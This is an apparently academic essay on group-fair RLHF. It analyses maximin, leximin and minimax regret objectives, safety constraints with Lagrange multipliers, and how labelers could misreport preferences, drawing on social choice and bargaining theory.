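Excluding preferences about other people can produce a result that everyone likes less. In an example by the economist Amartya Sen, which Chang examines, a prude and a lewd man share one copy of *Lady Chatterley's Lover*. If only personal preferences count, the lewd man should read it. But the prude would rather read it himself than let the lewd man enjoy it, and the lewd man would enjoy the prude's discomfort more than the book, so both would prefer that the prude read it. Chang's solution is to let people waive the rights that protect them. Similarly, a rule that protects group B from mockery should leave members of B free to ask for jokes about themselves.

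### Why discounting backfires under maximin

A developer who accepts one of these exclusions can apply it to an average by leaving a term out of the sum, but doing the same with a minimum can have the opposite of the intended effect.

Suppose the developer decides that everything C gains from y and z comes from B's humiliation, and discounts those gains by 90%. C's rewards become 1, 1.1 and 1.2. C now counts as even worse off, so B must lose more before the two groups are level. The best maximin policy uses z for 80% of responses, up from 57%. Chang rejects discounting for a different reason, which is that if persecutors' gains get any positive weight, enough persecutors will outweigh their victims.

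Removing the gains entirely leaves C with a reward of 1 whatever the model does. No policy can then raise the lowest reward above 1, so the best policy is the one that avoids the penalty for leaving the reference model, which is the reference model itself. If the reference model uses the three styles equally often, it still demeans B in a third of its responses.

Leximin avoids this result because, when nothing can be done for C, it ranks the options by how B fares and so selects x. The developer could also leave C out of the minimum, but that would disregard C's ordinary interests, which Harsanyi wanted to keep.

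### Prohibiting conduct before applying maximin

Dworkin doubted that officials could separate personal from external preferences in a vote, and treated rights as the practical solution. They block the decisions that external preferences are most likely to produce. A developer can do something similar by fixing which conduct the model must avoid and applying maximin only to the policies that remain:

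$$\max_\pi \; \min_g \; \mathbb{E}\big[r_g(x,y)\big] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}\big[c(x,y)\big] \le d$$

Here the cost $c(x,y)$ measures how harmful a response is, and $d$ is the highest average cost the developer will accept. The constraint comes from Safe RLHF, a 2023 method that trains for a single helpfulness reward instead of a minimum over groups. As *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) explains, annotators judge helpfulness and harmlessness separately. The developer then fits a reward model to the helpfulness judgments and a cost model to the harmlessness judgments.

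Kazeev and Phan (2026), in *Position*, defend this order of priority on broader grounds. They want competence to be the objective, with accuracy, honesty and lawfulness as constraints that "are not traded against the objective". A model can always satisfy the constraints by refusing, so some permitted policy always exists. However, an insult may be lawful, honest and free of factual error, so these three constraints would not necessarily protect B. Kazeev and Phan leave lawful but harmful responses to additional safety limits.

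If the developer gives every response in style z a cost of 1 and every other response a cost of 0, and sets $d = 0$, the policy can no longer use z. Maximin then selects y over x, because C gets 2 from occasional sneers and only 1 from respect. As Goodin pointed out, a harmful preference can still shape the choice among the options that an output filter leaves. To protect B fully, the developer would have to prohibit the sneers as well, or exclude C's enjoyment of them and use leximin.

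### Hard constraints and penalties

Algorithms usually enforce such a constraint with a multiplier $\lambda$, which sets the price of exceeding the limit. In the earlier picture of a game against an adversary, the adversary now chooses this price as well as the groups' weights. Leaving out the penalty for departing from the reference model, the game is

$$\max_\pi \; \min_{\alpha,\;\lambda \ge 0} \; \sum_g \alpha_g\, r_g(\pi) - \lambda\big(C(\pi) - d\big)$$

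where $C(\pi)$ is the policy's average cost. The weights $\alpha_g$ add up to 1, so no group can ever have a weight above 1. The multiplier has no upper limit. If the policy exceeds the permitted cost by any amount, the adversary can raise $\lambda$ until no group's gain is worth it. This is what makes the constraint hard.

Developers often cap the multiplier. The algorithm in *Robust General Utility for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) raises it when the estimated cost is above the limit and lowers it when the cost is below, up to a fixed maximum. *Safe RLHF-V* (2025), which covers models that handle images as well as text, sets a similar cap because the multiplier's size strongly affects training stability. Once the multiplier reaches its cap, the constraint is only a penalty that a large enough reward can outweigh.

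Maximin makes this more likely. Suppose that C's members are desperate, with a reward of −50 from both x and y and 3 from z, and that the cap on the multiplier is 10. Always using z instead of never using it would raise C's reward by 53 and add a penalty of only 10. The best policy uses z for 95% of its responses, and goes no higher only because B is then as badly off as C. In a population average, C's gain of 53 would add only 2.65, and x would be the best response even without a penalty. A penalty that works well in ordinary training may therefore fail under a maximin objective with the same groups. C's members would also have a reason to exaggerate their desperation.

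*Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) shows that to guarantee violations stay within the developer's tolerance, a fixed penalty needs a weight of at least the largest possible reward divided by that tolerance. With rewards of up to 9 and a tolerance of 0.01, the weight would have to be 900. The researchers instead use a moderate weight, which kept safety high in their experiments. Those experiments had one reward model and no group that could take over the objective.

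Even an uncapped multiplier limits only average harm. If the limit allows 5% of responses to be harmful and 5% of prompts concern B, the policy could demean B in every one of those responses and still comply. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* also enforces safety on average, because a limit on each response would make training depend on the worst response anyone could find. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) describes two methods that are stricter than an average limit, one that guarantees safety with high probability and another that constrains the whole distribution of harm scores. A simpler way to protect B would be a separate limit on harmful responses to prompts about B.

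### Who sets the constraint

The cost model learns what counts as harmful from annotators, so it can have the same problems as pooled rewards. If ten of eleven annotators consider a religious minority's advice on marriage harmful, a pooled cost model will learn to treat it that way. Maximin doesn't protect the minority here, because it applies only to policies that satisfy the constraint.

Developers can instead write the limits down, as in constitutional AI, a method from Anthropic in which people draw up a list of principles. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues, 2024) describes how these principles are used in training. A model repeatedly revises its answers using principles from the list. Another model then compares pairs of answers against the principles, and its judgments become training data for a reward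 model. In this method, even a principle worded as a prohibition acts through a reward, which other rewards could outweigh if the developer simply added them together.

A written list is easier to criticise than a cost model, but someone still has to write it. Conitzer and colleagues note that the researchers who introduced constitutional AI chose their principles in a fairly ad hoc way, and that developers must decide who has a say. Halpern and colleagues add that a constitution itself combines people's preferences about principles, and that someone must use discretion when the principles conflict. Kazeev and Phan distrust negotiation because negotiating with people who hold unacceptable values may end in endorsing those values. They would tie the limits to external standards, such as whether a claim is true or whether officials apply rules predictably. External standards work better for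 judging accuracy than for deciding when a joke demeans someone.

*Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) accepts that a model serving many viewpoints need not support every preference people express. It recommends that researchers report what they prohibit, who defined the prohibition, and whether it suppresses some populations more than others. It adds that in high-stakes settings, predictive accuracy may not be enough to justify the limits, and the people affected or a public institution may need a role in setting them. Such a report would show how often the constraint blocks requests from groups A, B and C. A high rate for C could mean that the constraint is working or that the majority has banned an unpopular way of life, so someone would have to read the blocked requests to tell which.

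### Combining group welfare with safety limits

An and Du (2026), in *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice*, treat combining group welfare with hard safety constraints as an open problem, and warn that soft constraints "may fail silently". The difficulty is in training a real network when every group's reward and the cost are uncertain estimates. The combined objective is easy to write down, and if a developer could choose the probability of every response directly, optimising it would be a well-behaved problem with no local peaks to get stuck on.

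Existing methods solve parts of the problem. *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (2026) optimises several objectives while enforcing others as constraints, but it combines the optimised objectives with fixed weights and does not protect the lowest. *Projection Optimization* (2025) restates maximin as a requirement that every objective reach some threshold, and extends the approach to several groups that each have their own set of acceptable outcomes. A developer could add safety as one more set, but when no policy satisfies every set, the method selects the one that comes closest, so safety violations can be traded against the groups' demands.

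Even a perfect solution to this problem would leave the expensive-tastes objection largely intact. Suppose that C's members are the enthusiasts for elaborate prose, with the original rewards of 1, 2 and 3. None of the three styles harms anyone in the relevant sense, so the constraint excludes none of them. Maximin again selects z, and A and B lose as much as before. The developer could prevent this by prohibiting z, but that would mean treating an inconvenient style as misconduct and using a rule against harm to suppress unpopular tastes.

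## Incentives to appear dissatisfied

In the examples so far, people report their preferences honestly. Maximin gives them a reason not to, because it puts the weight on whichever group seems least satisfied. A rule is strategyproof if nobody can gain by misreporting their preferences, whatever other people report. Maximin is not strategyproof, as the original example with three groups shows.

C has no reason to lie in that example, because its honest rewards of 1, 2 and 3 already secure its favourite style, z. A, the 70% majority, has the most to gain. Suppose the developer asks each group to rate the styles, and A subtracts 8 from all its true rewards, reporting 1, −2 and −5 instead of 9, 6 and 3. Under style x, A and C now both report a reward of 1, and any use of y or z pushes A's reported reward below 1, so maximin picks x. A's true reward rises from 3 to 9, and C's falls from 3 to 1.

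Smaller lies also help A. If A subtracts only 4, its true reward rises to 6. Each unit it subtracts raises its true reward by 0.75, until the policy always uses x. A doesn't need to know what the other groups will report. Subtracting the same amount from all its rewards leaves its ranking of policies unchanged and only makes it more likely to count as the worst off. Apart from ties, such a lie can never lower a group's true reward.

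The other groups can do the same. If C subtracts 10 from its rewards, it becomes the worst off again and the policy returns to z. Neither group has a reason to stop at any particular point, and it soon becomes impossible to tell from the reports who is badly off.

A fixed rating scale limits how much a group can understate its satisfaction, but the group may still be able to understate it enough to benefit. In the earlier example of groups M and N, maximin uses each group's favourite style half the time if both report honestly. On a scale from 0 to 10, N, with 5% of users, could report 0 for M's favourite style and 3 for its own, instead of 3 and 9. Maximin would then use N's favourite style every time, raising N's true reward from 6 to 9 and lowering M's from 6 to 3.

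### The proof for MaxMin-RLHF

RLHF normally collects comparisons instead of ratings, so whether annotators can gain by lying depends on how the algorithm sets the level of each group's reward. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) proves that they can under MaxMin-RLHF. It represents each response as a list of numbers, called features, which might stand for its length or formality. Each annotator has a weight for every feature, and a response's reward is the weighted sum of its features. A response whose features are all zero is worth zero to everyone, so the weights determine the level of each response's reward as well as the differences between responses.

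Let $D_i$ be the answers that labeler $i$ gives when honest, $\tilde{D}_i$ the answers they would give if they pretended to have other weights, and $D_{-i}$ everyone else's answers. A training method that turns answers into a policy $\pi$ is strategyproof if, for every labeler and every pretence,

$$\mathbb{E}\big[r_i(\pi(D_i, D_{-i}))\big] \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}\big[r_i(\pi(\tilde{D}_i, D_{-i}))\big]$$

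Here $r_i$ is the labeler's true reward, and the expectation is over the randomness in people's answers. If a labeler can gain by lying, but never by more than a small amount $\varepsilon$, the method is $\varepsilon$-strategyproof.

The proof needs only two labelers and two responses. Labeler 1 has weights (1, 0), so they care only about the first feature. Labeler 2 has weights (1/2, 1/2). Response a has features (1/2, 1/2), and response b has features (3/4, 0).

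| | Response a | Response b |
|---|---|---|
| Labeler 1, honest | 1/2 | 3/4 |
| Labeler 2, honest | 1/2 | 3/8 |
| Lowest reward, honest reports | 1/2 | 3/8 |
| Labeler 1, lying | 0 | 3/4 |
| Lowest reward when labeler 1 lies | 0 | 3/8 |

With honest reports, MaxMin-RLHF picks a, which is worth 1/2 to each labeler. Labeler 1 would rather have b, and so claims to have weights (1, −1), as if they disliked the second feature, when in fact they don't mind it. With these weights, a appears to be worth 1/2 − 1/2 = 0 to labeler 1, and the rule picks b. This raises labeler 1's true reward to 3/4 and lowers labeler 2's to 3/8.

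The proof assumes unlimited data, ignores the penalty for leaving the reference model, and has the policy choose a single response. If the policy can mix a and b, the same lie makes it choose response a 3/7 of the time, and labeler 1 gets a reward of 9/14, or about 0.64. A bolder lie, claiming weights of (1, −3), makes response a seem worth −1, cuts its share to a fifth, and raises labeler 1's reward to 0.70.

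The lie doesn't look extreme in the data, since labeler 1 would choose b over a 68% of the time instead of an honest 56%. But labeler 1 would also have to answer other comparisons in line with the false weights, because a single pair of responses can't reveal both weights. Such a lie would be even harder to plan against MaxMin-RLHF as Chakraborty and colleagues ran it. Their reward models are networks whose reward levels aren't determined by the comparisons, so an annotator could hardly predict which false answers would make their own group look worse off.

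### Results from voting and fair division

Egalitarian rules have the same weakness in simpler settings, where it is clear how satisfied each person is. In the voting model of Aziz and colleagues, a rule chooses a mixture of outcomes, and a person's satisfaction is the share of the mixture they like. Suppose person 1 likes a and b, person 2 likes only b, and person 3 likes only c. Leximin uses b and c half the time each, so everyone gets 1/2. If person 1 claims to like only a, no two people appear to like the same outcome, and leximin uses each outcome a third of the time. Person 1 still likes b, so they get 2/3, while the other two drop to 1/3.

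Under this rule, people never gain by pretending to like extra outcomes, but they can gain by hiding that they like one. Aziz and colleagues therefore consider excluding people from outcomes they claim to dislike. For example, a club can refuse to admit members to meetings they said they couldn't attend, and a cable company can block channels. If person 1 can't enjoy b after claiming to dislike it, the lie yields only 1/3. Aziz and colleagues prove that no one can gain by lying under leximin when such exclusion is possible.

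Exclusion isn't possible with a television signal that anyone can pick up, or with a single policy that serves everybody. An annotator who falsely claims to hate plain answers will still get them and enjoy them. Conitzer and colleagues suggest that groups who disagree strongly might have separate AI systems. This comes closest to exclusion, because each group would have to use the system its own feedback produced. But a developer who can give every group its own system has much less need for a maximin rule.

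Botan, de Haan and colleagues (2021), in *Egalitarian Judgment Aggregation*, study rules that combine people's yes-or-no answers to logically connected questions into a collective set of answers. They measure a person's dissatisfaction by the number of questions on which the collective answer differs from that person's own. A rule has the maximin property if it keeps this number as low as possible for the most dissatisfied person. Botan and colleagues prove that no strategyproof rule has this property.

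Their proof uses six questions with only four logically consistent sets of answers: no to everything, yes to the first two, yes to the first three, and yes to everything. Suppose one person honestly answers no throughout and another honestly answers yes to the first three. The maximin compromise is yes to the first two, which differs from the first person's answers on two questions and from the second person's on one. If the second person exaggerates and claims to favour yes on all six, the compromise moves to yes on the first three, which is what they wanted.

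The same paper also shows that under any rule with the maximin property, nobody can gain by abstaining or by reporting the exact opposite of what they think. Rules that minimise the gap between the most and least satisfied people don't prevent either. Someone worried that people will lie therefore has a reason to prefer maximin to strict equality, even though neither is strategyproof.

A lie may help the person who tells it but be hard to find, because whether it works often depends on what other people report. In *Fair and Efficient Allocations Without Obvious Manipulations*, Psomas and Verma (2022) study lies that are easy to find. They call a manipulation obvious if it improves either the worst or the best result a person could get, given everything the others might report. In their setting, people divide items that can't be split, such as paintings. Each person's values for the items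 add up to 1, so nobody can seem needier by reporting lower values for every item. Psomas and Verma prove that every rule that maximises the worst-off person's value is still obviously manipulable.

For example, suppose that two people share two items. Ann values them at 0.6 and 0.4, and Ben values them at 0.9 and 0.1. To make the lower of their two values as high as possible, the rule gives Ben the first item and Ann the second, which she values at 0.4. If Ann claims to value the first item at 1 and the second at 0, the second would seem worthless to her, so the rule gives her the first. If the rule also favours Ann in ties, this lie guarantees her at least 0.6 whatever Ben reports, whereas honesty guarantees her only 0.4.

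Conitzer and colleagues point out that people may have less incentive to vote strategically if they don't know how others will vote, though a designer often can't count on them not knowing. Even complete ignorance of other people's reports doesn't protect against an obvious manipulation. Maximin does worse in this respect than maximising the total value. Psomas and Verma show that a rule that maximises the total value is obviously manipulable with two people, but not with three or more if it breaks ties in a suitable way.

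### Whether averaging is any better

Labelers can also manipulate methods that maximise average reward. Kleine Buening and colleagues use the same two responses to show this for Pessimistic Social Welfare, which maximises a cautious estimate of that average. Labeler 1 again has weights (1, 0), but labeler 2 now has weights (0, 1). The honest rewards add up to 1 for a and 3/4 for b, so the method picks a. If labeler 1 claims weights of (1, −1), the total for a falls to 1/2 and the method picks b. Labeler 1's true reward rises by 1/4, while labeler 2's falls from 1/2 to 0.

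A single liar can greatly reduce welfare when preferences are averaged. In another of their examples, all labelers but one want the same feature, and response a provides almost as much of it as possible. The remaining labeler wants a second feature, which response b provides in a tiny quantity. Response b also has a lot of a third feature that nobody cares about. The remaining labeler lies and claims to care intensely about this third feature, so b wins and welfare falls from close to its maximum to almost nothing. The lie works because the other labelers' preferences are so weak individually that their sum only matches the greatest strength a single labeler can claim.

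Maximin and averaging both reward lying, but a small group can gain far more from it under maximin because a bounded scale protects an average better. When N, which has 5% of users, lied within a scale from 0 to 10, it took complete control of the maximin policy. Under an average, N's five members in every 100 users could claim a total gain of at most 50, while M's 95 members would lose 570, so the policy wouldn't change.

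Averaging votes is safer than averaging ratings because voters can't exaggerate how strongly they feel. In the voting model of Aziz and colleagues, choosing the outcome that the most people like is strategyproof, although it ignores minorities. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that ordinary RLHF on pooled comparisons would also be strategyproof if people's answers contained no randomness, because each comparison would then be a simple vote. Real answers are noisier, so people can exaggerate. For example, someone who would honestly pick a response 56% of the time can pick it every time.

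The result also assumes that the trained model is given the same pairs of options as the annotators were, and chooses between them with the learned probabilities. A policy that searches for the response with the highest pooled reward is closer to a Borda count, which is easy to manipulate. Suppose 55 people rank three responses in the order p, q, r, and 45 rank them q, p, r. With two points for a first place and one for a second, p beats q by 155 to 145. If the 45 falsely rank p last, p drops to 110 points and q wins.

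### What full protection would cost

The most direct response would be to use only strategyproof methods. But Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that with $k$ labelers and no restriction on their preferences, any strategyproof method will in some cases achieve no more than $1/k$ of the welfare of the best policy, however much data it has.

The proof treats labelers as voters and responses as candidates, and relies on the Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem. Under this theorem, if at least three candidates can win, the only strategyproof way to choose one without randomness is to let a fixed voter, called the dictator, decide. The dictator's favourite response may be worth 1 to them and almost nothing to anyone else, while another response is worth nearly 1 to everybody. With ten labelers, the dictator's choice then has a total value of about 1, compared with nearly 10 for the other response.

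Choosing the dictator at random doesn't avoid the problem. Suppose each of the ten labelers has a different favourite, worth 1 to them and almost nothing to the rest, but all ten share a second choice worth 0.99 to each. A random dictator always picks somebody's favourite, so each labeler gets about 0.1 on average, while the shared second choice would have given everyone 0.99. Random methods can also restrict the choice to a fixed pair of responses, but when there are many responses, that pair will usually leave out the good compromise.

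Kleine Buening and colleagues state the limit for average welfare, but the same example also implies one for maximin. The lowest reward can't exceed the average, so a strategyproof method gives the worst-off labeler a reward of at most about 0.1, while maximin with honest reports would guarantee 0.99.

This is a worst case. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that a random dictatorship can lose almost all of the available welfare in their setting too, when a few people care a great deal about something and a large majority mildly prefers the opposite. They then computed the loss for real preferences about kidney allocation, food donations, chatbot responses and trolley problems. The loss was limited in all four datasets because that pattern didn't arise.

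Dropping maximin would not remove the conflict between fairness and honesty either. Aziz and colleagues start from an earlier theorem about a much weaker fairness requirement in their voting model, under which each of $n$ people must get an outcome they like at least $1/n$ of the time. No strategyproof rule can guarantee this and also be efficient, meaning that no other mixture would make somebody better off and nobody worse off. Rules that give groups influence in proportion to their size also face this problem, and *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (2025) bounds the gain from misreporting under one such method but does not eliminate it.

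### The pessimistic median

Kleine Buening and colleagues propose a partial remedy that replaces the average with a median. Conitzer and colleagues give an example of why this helps. Three evaluators honestly rate a response 3, 6 and 6, which gives a mean of 5. If the first evaluator reports 0 to pull the result closer to 3, the mean falls to 4 but the median stays at 6.

The proposed method applies this idea to the labelers' weights.

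1. Estimate each labeler's weights from their comparisons, together with a margin of error.
2. For each feature, take the median of the labelers' weights. Because of the margins of error, this produces a range of possible medians.
3. Score every policy by the lowest reward it could have under any of those medians.
4. Choose the policy with the highest score.

The last two steps make the method pessimistic, meaning it prefers policies that do well even if the estimates are wrong. If three labelers give humour weights of 2, 1 and −1, the median is 1 and the policy should be funny. If the third labeler claims a weight of −100 instead, the median is still 1.

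Even if the method resists exaggeration on each feature, a labeler might lie about one feature to get more of another when the two come bundled together, as labeler 1 did in the proof about MaxMin-RLHF. The method therefore assumes that the available policies form a hyperrectangle, a box with any number of dimensions, so that the developer can set the average level of each feature independently of the others. The best policy then raises each feature as far as possible if its median weight is positive and lowers it as far as possible if the weight is negative. A labeler who wants more of a feature can only help to make its median positive, and an honest report already does that.

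This is a strong assumption. It rules out the example with responses a and b, because the only policies available there are mixtures of the two, which form a line rather than a box. Features of real text are also often linked. A very short reply can't be fully informative, and ornate prose is usually harder to read.

Even with the assumption, the method is only approximately strategyproof, because estimation errors can give a median the wrong sign. The bound on what a labeler can gain by lying shrinks with the square root of the number of comparisons per labeler, so four times as many comparisons halve it. The comparisons also have to cover everything the policy might be made to do, not only what the best policy does, because a liar may be trying to make it behave differently.

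The larger problem for worst-group training is that the method is designed for average welfare. The median is close to the average when there are many labelers and their weights come from a well-behaved distribution, but extreme values have little effect on it. If 95% of labelers want plain prose, the other 5% don't affect the median, however badly off they are. The method resists lies about dissatisfaction largely because it also fails to respond to a small group's real dissatisfaction.

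Other proposals give labelers a reason to be honest over time. *Online Learning from Strategic Human Feedback in LLM Fine-Tuning* (Hao and Duan, 2024) adjusts each labeler's weight as feedback comes in, so that the most accurate labelers gain influence. *Truthful Online Preference Aggregation for LLM Fine-Tuning in Mobile Crowdsourcing* (2026) likewise aims to make honesty the best way for crowd workers to earn influence or payment in the long run. These methods make sense when there is a right answer, but it is less clear how they would apply when some people like ornate prose and others don't.

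### Lying, acquiring a taste and acting together

A person who pretends to have an expensive taste may give the same answers as one who has acquired it, but ends up better off. When A's members report rewards 8 lower than their true ones, they get style x and a true reward of 9. If they really became so hard to please that every reward fell by 8, they would also get x, but their reward would be 1, less than the 3 they started with. In the voting example, person 1 gets 2/3 by pretending not to like b, but would get only 1/3 if they really stopped liking it. Louis, who really acquires his taste for claret, also ends up with less welfare.

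People are therefore less tempted to acquire a taste than to lie, but strategyproofness doesn't protect against acquired tastes, because the people who have them report honestly. Exclusion doesn't deter them either, since somebody who truly dislikes a meeting loses nothing when the club keeps them out. People with an acquired taste may have a claim to some help, depending on which account of responsibility is right, but feigned dissatisfaction gives nobody a claim.

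How many people have to lie depends on how the developer forms groups. MaxMin-RLHF uses a group's average reward, which dilutes a lie by one member. If A has 700 members and one of them subtracts 8 from their ratings, the group's average falls by about 0.011, and each member gains less than 0.009. To lower the average by 8 alone, that person would have to subtract 5,600, which is impossible on any ordinary rating scale. Members of a large group would need to act together, although a widely shared post telling them how to answer might be enough.

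Clustering can make the task easier, because a few dozen members of A who give the same false answers may get their own reward model and as much influence as a far larger group. One person with enough accounts could do the same. The voting example is more extreme, because person 1's lie works even if a thousand people with the same tastes vote honestly. Leximin treats the liar as a new kind of voter who needs satisfying. The thousand honest voters also get 2/3, so they have no reason to object.

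### Evidence from practice

There seems to be little direct evidence that annotators or users do any of this. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove what strategic labelers could achieve, and Hao and Duan test their method in simulations. Both papers and *Truthful Online Preference Aggregation* assume that labelers are strategic, and none of them reports cases of people lying to steer a model.

Many annotators probably have no reason to exaggerate their dissatisfaction. A contractor paid by the task may never use the model, and is unlikely to know how the developer will combine the answers or who else is in the same group. The incentive would be stronger if a company invited the public to shape a model they use every day and announced that it would prioritize the least satisfied users.

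People who pretend to be dissatisfied would also be hard to catch. Comparisons from someone who pretends to hate plain prose can look exactly like those from someone who really hates it. A developer could instead test the training method by having a program search for the false report that would benefit a group the most. If the search misses that report, the method will appear safer than it is. An and Du describe this weakness in work on auctions run by neural networks.

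There is better evidence that annotators' answers are unreliable for non-strategic reasons. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, argue that people often answer without having a real opinion, or form one on the spot from cues in the question. In two RLHF datasets, they found that inconsistency was systematic and leaned in particular directions. Removing the most inconsistent annotators reversed the majority's verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts and moved average ratings by more than 13 points on a 100-point scale.

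Careless answers can distort a maximin policy as much as lies can. Suppose a group truly prefers one response to another by 2 units of reward, but its members answer half of the comparisons at random. They choose the one they prefer 69% of the time instead of 88%, and the estimated gap shrinks to 0.8. If the developer sets every group's reward for the reference model at zero, a group that answered entirely at random would have an estimated reward of zero whatever the model did. Once every other group rose above zero, this group would count as the worst off and receive all the weight.

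## Measuring satisfaction against what each group could get

The group that answered at random counted as the worst off only because the developer had set every group's reward for the reference model to zero. Every maximin policy trained on comparisons depends on a choice like this. Suppose C's members answer exactly as before, but the developer adds 7 to each of C's fitted rewards, making them 8 for style x, 9 for y and 10 for z. The lowest reward under x is now B's 7, and maximin picks x instead of z.

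C's answers can't show which set of rewards is right, because comparisons reveal only the gaps between rewards, and the gaps are the same in both sets. Adding 4 instead of 7 would make y the maximin choice, and adding 6 or more would make x the maximin choice, so the same comparisons are compatible with any of the three styles being chosen. A's lie about its ratings worked in the same way, but here everyone has answered honestly.

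### What would fix the levels

To call C worse off than A, a developer needs an anchor, an outcome for which it can say how satisfied each group is. The reference model is the most convenient one. If it uses the three styles equally often, its average reward is 6 for A, 5.3 for B and 2 for C, and the developer can subtract these averages so that every group starts at zero. Maximin then picks the policy that makes the smallest gain of any group over the reference model as large as possible. But C loses 1 for every 3 that A gains, so no policy benefits both. With the usual penalty for leaving the reference model, the best policy is the reference model itself. *Minimax Regret Learning for Data with Heterogeneous Sub-populations* (Mo, Tang and colleagues, 2024) describes the same problem in statistics. Methods that measure every group against a common baseline tend to give results close to that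 baseline, and work well only if it is reasonable.

A developer could instead assume that some response, such as a refusal, leaves everyone equally dissatisfied. This is hard to believe for medical questions, because a refusal is worse for someone who has no doctor to ask. Ratings of overall satisfaction would also let the developer compare levels of satisfaction between groups, but only if a 3 out of 10 means the same thing to every group. Dworkin's example of Jack and Jill gives reason to doubt that it does.

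A rule that maximizes the population average doesn't need this information, because adding 7 to C's rewards raises every style's average by 0.35 and leaves their order unchanged. The rule does need the groups' rewards to be in the same units, and comparisons alone don't fix those units. A gap of 1 between two responses means that people choose the better one 73% of the time. If C's members choose more carefully than A's, their gaps will look larger even if they feel no more strongly. Brodkey and colleagues rule this out by assuming that everyone's choices are equally noisy.

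Differences within a group also cause a problem. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) explains that nobody can learn an average reward from anonymous comparisons when people's preferences differ. Suppose 32% of a group prefer response a to b by 4 units, and 68% prefer b by 1 unit. The pooled answers split evenly, so the fitted gap is zero, although a is better by about 0.6 units on average. The rewards in the three-group example are averages of this kind, so a developer would have to know who gave which answers to recover them.

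### Regret and normalised reward

Two repairs remove the arbitrary levels by comparing each group with itself. Minimax regret starts from a group's ceiling, written $r_g^*$, and subtracts what the group actually gets. It then chooses the policy whose largest shortfall is as small as possible:

$$\min_\pi \; \max_g \; \big[\, r_g^* - r_g(\pi) \,\big]$$

The other repair applies maximin to normalised rewards, which count each group's worst available outcome as 0 and its best as 1:

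$$\max_\pi \; \min_g \; \frac{r_g(\pi) - r_g^{\min}}{r_g^* - r_g^{\min}}$$

Adding 7 to C's rewards raises both its ceiling and its worst outcome by 7, so neither result changes. The table applies both measures to the original rewards, where the ceilings are 9, 7 and 3. Each cell with three numbers lists the values for A, B and C in that order.

| Style | Regret | Largest regret | Normalised reward | Lowest normalised reward |
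|---|---|---|---|---|
| x | 0, 0, 2 | 2 | 1, 1, 0 | 0 |
| y | 3, 1, 1 | 3 | 0.5, 0.75, 0.5 | 0.5 |
| z | 6, 4, 0 | 6 | 0, 0, 1 | 0 |

Using x and y half the time each lowers the largest regret to 1.5, shared by A and C, and no policy lowers it further. Using x three quarters of the time and z otherwise gives the same largest regret, but raises B's regret from 0.5 to 1. Normalised maximin picks y, where the lowest normalised score is 0.5. Mixing x and z equally gives the same lowest score, but reduces B's score from 0.75 to 0.5, so leximin breaks the tie in favour of y.

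Both policies are much better for A and B than style z, which leaves them with 3 each. A gets 7.5 under minimax regret and 6 under normalised maximin. But under either rule, A and B together still lose 47 units of reward relative to x for each unit that C gains, only slightly fewer than the 52 under plain maximin. Both rules stop moving reward to C earlier than plain maximin does, but neither accounts for how many people bear the losses. In the game against an adversary, minimax regret still puts 75% of the weight on C, which is 15 times its share of the population.

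Regret does distinguish C from D, the neglected group that style v would suit very well. Both get 1 from x, but C's regret is 2 and D's is 8, so D has the stronger claim from the first step of training. For A, B and D together, minimax regret uses v 94% of the time, compared with 73% under maximin. If C and D are in the same population and D is stuck at 4 out of a possible 9, D's regret of 5 exceeds any regret C could have, so C no longer takes priority over D.

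Minimax regret also avoids the worst of the problem in Harsanyi's treatment case. In the dial example, under maximin, the dial goes all the way from x to z, even though C gains less and less. Under minimax regret, it stops at about 0.21, where each member of A loses 1.9 units for each further unit that a member of C gains. C's regret shrinks as C approaches the most it could get, so its last small gains no longer have priority.

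The usual penalty gives regret a convenient form. Let $\pi_g^*$ be the policy that ordinary RLHF would produce from group $g$'s feedback alone, and let $J_g(\pi)$ be the group's reward minus the penalty. The closed form for the best policy makes the group's reward equal to $\beta \log(\pi_g^*/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ plus a constant. When this is substituted into the regret, the constant cancels and leaves

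$$J_g(\pi_g^*) - J_g(\pi) = \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_g^*)$$

Minimax regret therefore selects the policy closest to the policies each group would have chosen for itself. With $\beta = 1$ and a reference model that uses the styles equally often, this policy uses x 56% of the time, y 29% and z 15%. The maximin policy used z 67% of the time under the same conditions. *Policy-labeled Preference Learning* (2025) proves a related result for multi-step tasks, where regret is uniquely determined even though the level of reward can shift from one step to the next.

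### The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution

Normalised maximin is closely related to a solution in bargaining theory that the economists Ehud Kalai and Meir Smorodinsky proposed in 1975. Two parties negotiate over a set of possible agreements, and each gets a fallback payoff if they fail to agree. Each party's maximum gain is the most it could get above its fallback without pushing the other below theirs. The solution is the best agreement that gives both parties the same fraction of their maximum gains. If one could gain at most 100 and the other at most 10, they might gain 60 and 6.

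Kalai and Smorodinsky showed that, for two parties, this is the only solution with these four properties. It leaves no way to make one party better off without making the other worse off, treats parties in identical positions alike, doesn't depend on the zero or unit of either party's scale, and never makes a party worse off when the available agreements become more favourable to it and the other party's maximum stays the same. The third property makes the solution attractive for rewards fitted to comparisons.

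Normalised maximin applies the same idea, with each group's worst available outcome as its fallback. When there are three groups, the equal-fraction rule needs a correction, which leximin over normalised rewards provides. Giving A, B and C each exactly half of their range requires an equal mix of x and z, but y would raise B to three quarters without making A or C worse off.

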